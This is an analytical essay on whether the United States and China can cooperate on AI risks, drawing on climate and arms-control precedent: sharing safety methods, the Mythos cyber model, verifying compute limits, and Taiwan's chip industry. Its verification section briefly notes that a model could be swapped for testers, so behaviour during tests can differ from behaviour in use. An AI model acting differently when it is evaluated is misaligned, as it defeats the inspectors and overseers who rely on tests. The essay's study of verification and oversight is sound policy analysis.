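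Sharing safety knowledge was an easier choice in one case involving nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The links don't make a weapon more powerful, and Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

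But a lock can also encourage its owner to take more risks. According to RAND, American officials decided against sharing the devices with Pakistan partly because they feared that a country more confident in its control would keep its weapons closer to launch. Safer AI could similarly encourage a rival to use AI more often or for riskier jobs. Suppose a shared technique makes an accident 25 percent less likely each time the Chinese army uses a model, and the army responds by using the model 50 percent more. The expected number of accidents then rises by 12.5 percent (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). Sharing the technique would reduce expected accidents only if use grew by less than a third.

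RAND advised in January 2025 that Washington would be safer avoiding technical cooperation and instead discussing how to manage risks, report incidents and define red lines, the levels of ability or behaviour that should cause alarm. The United States could learn from such talks, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND also recommended that experts from the two countries get to know each other before they need to cooperate. Earlier contacts had made it easier to share the nuclear devices with the Soviet Union, and a lack of them had made it harder with China and Pakistan.

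RAND considers the objection that China's researchers will discover most American secrets anyway. It replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to keep methods secret if they mainly increase capability, but a weaker one if they mainly increase safety, because an accident in China is more likely while Chinese developers lack a good safeguard.

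### Who can measure 25 percent safer?

Sheehan, who proposes more broadly that each country make its own AI safer in parallel, has a rule of thumb for deciding which techniques to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but both percentages depend heavily on what people measure.

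Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 4 percent of harmful requests, and a new safeguard cuts this to 3 percent. By that measure the model is 25 percent safer, but the safeguard hardly helps against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls only from 98 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) to 95 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

Small gains in capability can be just as misleading. A model that gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task 36 percent of the time, if any mistake ruins it. Raising its accuracy to 97 percent per step raises the completion rate to 54 percent. Depending on which rate they compared, one tester could call the model 2 percent more capable and another could call it 50 percent more capable.

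It is also unclear who would do the measuring. An American company can try a technique on its own models, but a Chinese model might gain more or less from it. Chinese developers could report their own results, but they would have a reason to play down any gain in capability. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that almost all of China's models are open. American testers could therefore download one, apply the technique, and measure the effect before deciding whether to share it. Chinese testers could not do the same with a model that an American company keeps on its own servers, and neither side could test a model that doesn't exist yet.

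Even accurate percentages would not settle the matter for a government worried about relative gains. If American developers already use the technique, sharing it makes only the Chinese models more capable. Under Sheehan's rule, Washington would accept a slightly smaller lead in return for a lower risk of an accident in China that also harms Americans. If officials find direct technical exchange too risky, Sheehan suggests they discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

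### Mythos

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to separate defence from attack. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break in. According to Anthropic, the model could find and exploit such flaws on its own. The company decided not to release it to the public and set up Project Glasswing to help organisations protect their systems against the attacks that Mythos made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

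The refusal is understandable because Anthropic could not have let a Chinese institution find flaws in the institution's own software without also letting it find flaws in American software.

Repairs are easier to share. When a software company fixes a flaw in a common operating system, the update protects a hospital in Wuhan as well as one in Ohio, if both install it. Glasswing can therefore make China safer without any Chinese members. But its members have little reason to check software that only Chinese organisations use. Updates can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not updated.

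Anthropic next tried to separate the model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later, the US government issued the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. Because the order restricted foreign access in general, the problem of sharing such a model extends beyond rivals.

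MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access to the latest American models might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they want to keep the subject off the agenda of the AI talks because the analyst Paul Triolo considers it "politically radioactive" in Washington. Mythos was not an isolated case. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and at first limited its most powerful features in that area to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

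Companies also held back their best technology from CERC, but a Chinese building without an American sealant only wastes some heat. If a Chinese bank can't use a model like Mythos, someone else may use an AI model to find flaws in the bank's software before the bank does.

### A warning without the details

Cryptography offers a better chance of sharing defensive knowledge without enabling attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone's data at risk.

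More serious discoveries followed. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

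Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

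The companies have good reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing them might help thieves read encrypted data they have already stolen. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting such data to unlock later. A bank can protect future messages by changing its encryption, but not copies stolen last year.

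The remedy is public, unlike the method of attack. The American standards for post-quantum cryptography use different mathematics, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. A bank in Shanghai can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with its present encryption. Here a defender needs only the warning and the replacement, whereas with Mythos a defender needed much the same ability as an attacker.

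China still has to decide whether to believe the warning. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, and in 2014 the US standards agency withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator after reports that the NSA had put a back door in it. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that Washington will use the new weaknesses against anyone who is slow to switch, or that the recommended replacement is also flawed. More detail would make the warning more convincing but also more useful to an attacker.

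The secrecy may not last long in any case. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If a Chinese laboratory makes the next discovery of this kind, Beijing will probably hear about it first, because China has required companies since 2021 to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days. Beijing would then have to decide how much to tell Washington.

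## Can each side check what the other is doing?

Neither government would limit its AI for long without a way to check that the other was doing the same. The two countries have disagreed even about how to check climate promises, which may seem easier because anyone can sample the air. Their dispute over this held up the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009.

Four days before the summit ended, Broder and Kanter (2009) reported in the New York Times that China refused any international monitoring of its emissions and the United States would not support a deal without strict verification. On the last day, Obama told the other leaders that the checks "need not be intrusive, or infringe upon sovereignty" (Cooper and Broder, 2009). China and India had been arguing for months that outside monitoring would infringe on their sovereignty. They also considered it an insult to their own regulators,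 and according to Brookings' *The Copenhagen Incarnation of Trust but Verify*, it could remind their citizens of a time when foreigners dictated to them.

The two sides may partly have misunderstood each other. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth found that neither had clearly defined what the oversight would involve. Alex Wang of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told the site that the United States did not intend to send investigators to China.

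The summit's compromise, the Copenhagen Accord, asked developing countries to report on their climate measures every two years and to accept "international consultations" about the reports. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.N. Climate Change Conference, Copenhagen, Denmark, December 2009* (2010), China had resisted this review, and the accord left the details for later.

The Paris Agreement made the rules firmer. Its parties report their emissions and their progress every two years, with some leeway for poorer countries, and experts from other countries review the reports. The reviews must be non-intrusive and non-punitive and respect national sovereignty, which is roughly what Obama had offered. Reviewers can ask about a country's coal figures but cannot inspect its power stations, and a country that misses its own target faces no penalty. The United States, which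 had demanded strict checks in Copenhagen, missed the April 2025 deadline for the annual emissions inventory required under the UN climate convention.

### Counting coal and sampling air

Statisticians compile a national emissions inventory mostly by multiplying the amount of coal, oil and gas that a country burned by the carbon dioxide that a tonne of each releases. The result can be badly wrong if they have miscounted the fuel.

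China's statisticians had undercounted coal use for years. In 2015 they raised their figures for past use by up to 17 percent, as Buckley (2015) reported in *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks*. The correction for 2012 alone was 600 million tonnes, more than 70 percent of what the United States burned in a year, according to *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015). Burning that much coal releases almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Germany emitted from all its fossil fuels in a year.

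The undercount was probably due to poor counting rather than deceit. A 2013 economic census revealed gaps in the data, particularly from small companies and factories, according to Physics Today's *China burns more coal than previously reported* (2015). China also published the correction itself, which policy specialists quoted in Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* took as a sign of growing openness. Still, other governments had negotiated for years using a figure that left out more emissions than Germany produces.

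The correction did not change estimates of how much carbon dioxide was in the air, because scientists measure that directly. But an air sample doesn't show who emitted the gas. To find out, researchers compare readings from many stations and use weather models to trace the wind backwards from each one. This is difficult for carbon dioxide, because plants, soils and oceans release and absorb roughly twenty times as much as people emit, which makes any one country's emissions hard to detect.

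Satellites fill some of the gaps between stations. They measure how much sunlight the carbon dioxide or methane below them absorbs, which is enough to find a large methane leak or the plume from a big power station. They can also detect the heat and steam of a plant that its owner has reported as closed. Air samples and satellite images are much less specific than an inventory, which attributes emissions to particular industries, but they don't depend on the honesty and competence of the country's statisticians.

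### A banned gas over eastern China

Air sampling works much better for CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010. CFC-11 has no natural source, so its concentration should have fallen steadily as old foam and refrigerators released the last of it. But scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions had been rising since about 2013.

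*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global rise in emissions of the gas to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. Readings from outside Asia were consistent with a steady decline in emissions there. Using wind patterns, the researchers calculated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The rest may have come from regions too far from any station for the emissions to be detected.

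The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, but the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reported that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before the rise.

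Nobody had to enter a Chinese factory to discover the violation, and China stopped most of it once the evidence was public. But tracing the extra emissions took about six years from when they began. That delay was tolerable because the gas damages the ozone layer over decades.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Greenhouse gases can be measured in the air, but AI leaves no such trace. A data centre training a dangerous model gives off the same heat as one answering customers' questions. Outsiders can see quite a lot of the equipment but very little of what it does.

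| | Visible from outside | Needs inspection or cooperation | Can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who owns most advanced chips | Where each chip is | Smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Electricity records, what the chips are doing | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Almost nothing | Code, data and records of the run | Runs on undeclared chips |
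| Model behaviour | Answers from released models | Tests of unreleased models | Behaviour that the tests miss |
| Internal use | What companies choose to publish | Computer logs, interviews with staff | Small experiments |

Chips are the easiest part to count because only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Several proposed agreements include a registry that would follow every chip from the factory to a monitored building, but no such international registry exists.

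Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. That is roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable, because 10,000 chips fit in a fairly small building but need cooling towers or chillers normally found on a much larger one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample was small.

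Outsiders can also estimate a large site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity records would help find smaller sites, but foreign inspectors would need the local power company to cooperate. A government that disguised a data centre as, say, an aluminium smelter could hide far more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

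### Inside the building

Finding a data centre does not show what its owner is training there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that this work is permitted. They also have to check that the developer isn't doing other work in secret, whether on chips they know about or on hidden ones.

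Each side could check the training runs the other declares by repeating parts of them. The developer would save copies of the model at many points, along with the data used between them. An inspector would pick some of the intervals between copies at random, rerun the training and compare the results with the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals and the inspector reran 50, the chance of catching at least one false interval would be about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

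Even if inspectors confirmed that the declared training happened, the chips could have done other work as well. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the computation declared with the amount the chips could have done. An H100 chip can do about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. So 100,000 of them could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. If the developer had declared only 2 × 10²⁶, inspectors would want to know whether the chips had been idle for part of that time. Power meters could help them find out, and devices on the cables between chips could show whether the data traffic matched the declared work.

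Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technological layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Some chips already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a skilled adversary could get around them. The interception devices and sensors still need to be designed, manufactured and tested. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start using these with little preparation, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

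Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), because physical access can often make up for missing verification technology. For example, an inspector in the building can see whether the chips are switched off. But China rejected much milder checks on its emissions in 2009, and the US would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors in an OpenAI data centre.

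Anyone can easily test a released model's behaviour by asking it questions, and can download an open-weight model to examine it more closely. But a government that wanted to cheat would presumably keep its most dangerous model private. A developer might also recognise the testers' accounts and give them a safer model than other users get. So inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the same model the developer was using, and they could still miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

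Internal use of AI is even harder to check, because a company can use an unreleased model to design the next one without selling access to anybody. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These checks would be useful, but they are voluntary, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators invited by an American company.

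Computing records can be misleading too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log how long its chips spend on each task, so that outsiders can see whether it has moved them from research to serving customers. They concede that a basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel research. They think stronger auditing could bring the error as low as about 6 percent. For the 100,000 chips above, an error of that size could still leave about 2 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained every three months.

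Some research needs almost no computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check for or discourage forbidden research, though some are not ready to use. They include rewards for whistleblowers, AI programs that review a company's code, and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have been at power plants since 1978.

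Researchers usually have to test an idea on a larger scale to know whether it works, which makes the research easier to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could interview many of them. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and inspectors can't expect a copy of a model to report violations as a human researcher might.

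### The shrinking training run

A limit on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Limits on carbon dioxide don't have this problem, since a tonne emitted in 2030 will warm the planet about as much as a tonne emitted today.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Combining these figures with the speed of an H100 gives the training time for sites of different sizes.

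| | Operations needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |

Today, a secret project would probably use a site large enough for satellites to find. In two years, it could train an equally capable model in less than three months with 1,000 chips, in a building that looks much like any other from above. After only one year, the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Dean and Larsen's stronger audit could miss would be enough to train such a model.

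The pace is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' more direct estimates, which they considered unreliable, ranged from a twofold to a 400-fold improvement a year. If efficiency only doubled each year, the 36-fold reduction in the last row would take a little over five years instead of two. The limit would still become less effective, but governments would have more time to adjust it.

The training compute thresholds that governments have used to decide which AI models deserve special attention may already be too high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an American framework for controlling AI exports, which the Trump administration later dropped. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of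 the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

The disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to base an international agreement on monitoring chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the anonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. The post mentions Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that assumes inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so Anthropic's most capable ones may have used more computation. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposed agreements with a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times what most of that year's Claude models used.

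Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year, but then inspectors would have to watch many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100s use.

Governments could instead limit what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would pause at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. This limit wouldn't go out of date when training became more efficient. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later stages of training, so the limit wouldn't cover abilities gained in them. Outsiders also couldn't see a model's loss, so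 a rival would have to trust the company's figure or inspect the model.

### What an inspector could steal

China's objections in Copenhagen were more about sovereignty and dignity than secrets. Knowing exactly how much coal a Chinese power station burned would do very little to help an enemy. With weapons, the information that proves compliance can be dangerous. An inspector who counts missiles has to learn where they are, and an enemy could use their locations to destroy them.

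The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because each country wants to see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack (cited in Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). If a country would have to reveal more than it safely can to convince its rival, they cannot reach a deal, even if both want one.

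Better information generally makes climate promises more credible, but the AI inspection most likely to catch a violation might also give away the technology that the two countries are competing over. A nuclear inspector can't carry away a warhead, but an AI model is a file, and someone who copied it would have the whole thing. Training code and data would be nearly as valuable.

Baker and colleagues hope to let an inspector test a model without seeing the developer's secrets. The developer would put its model into a sealed computer that both sides had examined, and the inspector would add a test. The computer would run the test and reveal only whether the model passed. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. But Anthropic and the British government are on good terms, while China and the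 United States would each have to believe that the other's chips had no back door.

Some checks are less sensitive. The location of a large data centre is much less secret than the models inside it, and satellites can often spot the building anyway. Baker and colleagues observe that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though each could have used the information to choose targets. An agreement that relied on counting chips and switching some of them off would therefore be easier to verify than one that required detailed tests of each side's best models.

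### How late is too late?

China's coal correction also illustrates how little a hidden violation might affect the climate. According to the IPCC, every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so an uncounted billion tonnes adds less than a thousandth of a degree. Other countries might feel cheated when they found out, but they would be in no immediate danger and could still respond.

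A year of secret AI work could matter far more than a year of hidden emissions. If a country used the time to build AI that greatly speeds up further research, its rival might discover the violation too late to catch up. This assumes that a lead would last, which critics of the race doubt. But governments that believe it would last will want to discover cheating within months, and in the CFC-11 case discovery took about six years.

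Gan estimates how much time they might have. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to pause, and the follower, which is six months behind, then secretly resumes. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months rather than six to reach the point where the leader stopped, because it has been learning from the leader and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so research would go faster once resumed. If the follower resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

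The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and the more the agreement costs. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months, when the time to catch up has fallen to about 6.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not work even at the start. Joint commitments to safety research, if each side could verify them, would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause that Plan A calls for.

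These are only illustrations, since nobody knows how much either government would value the pause. But it is probably true that a climate agreement can become easier to check as satellites improve, while an AI pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate, unless the agreement also limits the chips.

Gan also finds that a pause is more fragile when both sides have the same number of chips. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the American advantage in computing power, which Beijing wants to end, might make Washington more willing to risk an agreement.

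### The case for optimism

Optimists reply that a serious AI project is very hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and that satellites can see the power lines. If analysts notice that a site uses too much or too little power for its declared purpose, inspectors can visit it. A serious project also costs billions of dollars and needs scarce chips and experts. *Why AGI is not like climate change* is otherwise pessimistic about cooperation, but it describes computing power as one of the few aspects of AGI development that outsiders can observe.

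The largest AI data centres, unlike the sources of carbon dioxide, are few enough to list by name. If the two governments agreed to pause only the largest training runs, soon and for a year or two, they could probably detect most serious violations with satellites, chip records, spies and some inspections. They would be much more confident if the agreement also stopped either side from stockpiling chips.

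Compute limits become less effective over time, which is a problem for any longer agreement. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't permanently prevent people from reaching a given level of AI ability. They see verification as a way to supervise the most capable models while defenders prepare for similar models to become cheap and common. For example, hospitals and power companies could use this time to repair software that a future model might attack. Rules on chip manufacturing could give them longer to prepare, but would considerably burden everyone who wants chips for harmless purposes.

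Scientists from rival countries can start developing verification technology before their governments agree on any limits. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. American and Chinese researchers have begun working together on verification for AI. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study of what the two countries could check and what they could learn from past cooperation. A trial on an old model with no valuable secrets would let each side try to cheat and see whether the other noticed.

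## Why does Taiwan weigh more on AI talks than on climate talks?

An agreement that relied on counting AI chips would depend heavily on Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones. Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing considers it part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons.

Issue linkage means that progress on one subject depends on another. Sometimes a government creates the link on purpose. Climate negotiations don't require any discussion of Taiwan, but Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited the island. With AI, the link would exist even if both governments wanted to ignore it. A limit on computing power would affect what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can sell and to whom, and the United States already restricts those sales to slow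 China's progress.

### Eight countermeasures

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. She was the most senior American politician to visit in 25 years, and Beijing treated the trip as support for Taiwanese independence. The Chinese army fired missiles into the sea around the island. On 5 August, the foreign ministry published eight further measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks, including one on safety at sea. It suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal help in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs, as well as the climate talks.

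Kerry, the American climate envoy, called the decision "disappointing and misguided". According to E&E News, he argued that it punished the world, and developing countries in particular, rather than the United States. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China had given plenty of warning and that the United States "cannot represent the whole world", as China Daily reported. The embassy added that China would keep working on climate change with other countries.

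Beijing stopped climate talks only with the United States, while staying in the Paris Agreement and continuing to build solar farms. Joanna Lewis, an energy professor at Georgetown University, told E&E News that China was looking for something that would "actually sting". The climate talks suited that purpose because the Biden administration cared a good deal about them. Suppose they were worth 10 to Washington and 4 to Beijing. Suspending them would make sense for Beijing only if a signal about Taiwan was worth more than 4, and giving up something it valued would make the signal more convincing.

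It is hard to tell whether suspending climate talks worked as a signal, because Pelosi had already left Taiwan when Beijing did it. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei, but China's missile launches were probably a stronger reason for that than the climate freeze. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society Policy Institute told E&E News that Beijing had previously seen merit in treating climate as an "oasis" in the relationship. After August 2022, however, American officials had to assume that any joint work on a shared danger could stop over an unrelated dispute. Kerry still argued, in Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*, that climate was the one area other disputes should not interrupt.

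The talks resumed in stages. At the UN climate conference in Egypt that November, Kerry said that he and Xie were meeting informally, without agendas, notes or decisions, and needed a signal from their presidents to go further. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November. Neither government announced an end to the suspension, but Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks* treated the meeting as the signal. Kottasová's *Kerry*, for CNN, reported that Kerry confirmed within days that formal talks had restarted. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) noted just after Bali that talks outside the conference had not resumed. This may be why Wang and Bland date the restart to 2023, when Kerry went to Beijing for several days of negotiations. If the restart is dated to November 2022, the freeze lasted about three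 and a half months.

That delay probably did little harm to the climate, since neither country's energy policy depended on monthly meetings. It could do more harm in AI talks, because a limit on computing power can quickly go out of date. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing power needed to train a given model falls by about 40 percent in three and a half months, so a limit that negotiators had nearly agreed on would already need revising. A broken channel for reporting AI incidents could do harm within hours.

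In September 2026, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, listed the 2022 suspension among the ways AI talks could fail. China also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese army did not connect the call. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because Washington was selling arms to Taiwan.

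### How a chip gets made

Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, does not own a chip factory. Its engineers design each chip with specialised software, most of it American. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp.

Nvidia sends the design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints it on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. A machine projects ultraviolet light in the pattern of one layer of the chip, and other machines etch material away or add more. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. A wafer takes about three months to finish and has room for about 60 chips the size of the H100, some of which will be faulty. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest layers, and most of the other equipment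 is American or Japanese.

An AI chip also needs very fast memory beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. This step, called advanced packaging, has at times limited the supply of AI chips more than printing the chips has. Other companies, many of them also Taiwanese, build the finished chips into servers.

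TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies in mid-2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Its share of frontier AI chips is larger, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on it. The common claim that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips comes from an industry study that put the island's share of the relevant factory capacity at 92 percent in 2019. That share has probably fallen a little since TSMC started production in Arizona.

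The United States can control the chip supply chain without owning most of it, because almost no one can make an advanced chip without American products. In October 2022, the Biden administration claimed authority over advanced AI chips made for China with American technology, wherever they are made. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use many American machines, so the company needs an American licence to make such chips for a Chinese customer.

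| Part of the chain | Where the main suppliers are | What Washington restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Sales to China's advanced factories |
| Printing | Taiwan | Advanced AI chips for Chinese customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Sales to China |
| Packaging | Taiwan | Work on chips from designers that Washington has not approved |
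| Finished chips | United States | Sales to China and, since November 2026, remote use by Chinese companies |

Washington needed Dutch and Japanese help for the controls in the first row, and the Cairo Review essay describes both countries as unwilling participants. Chips also get past the controls. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is thought to have obtained more than two million processors from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC cut off the supply in late 2024.

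### What a limit on computing power would run into

Suppose the United States has 10 million frontier AI chips and China has 2 million, and the two governments agree that neither country may have more than 10 million. Beijing would then ask to buy another 8 million. Washington could refuse, in which case the agreement would make the American lead permanent, or it could sell the chips and give up that lead in return for China's promise to stay within the limit.

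A climate target doesn't raise this problem, because China can promise to cut its emissions without needing US permission to buy anything. Tariffs on solar panels make such promises more expensive to keep, but no country has a monopoly on the equipment another needs.

Chinese officials have wanted relief from US export controls on chips for years, and they complained about them at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. Kimmel would leave the controls to the economic negotiators. That should work as long as the AI talks are about subjects like terrorists' use of chatbots, but it could not work for talks on limiting computing power, because the controls already limit China's.

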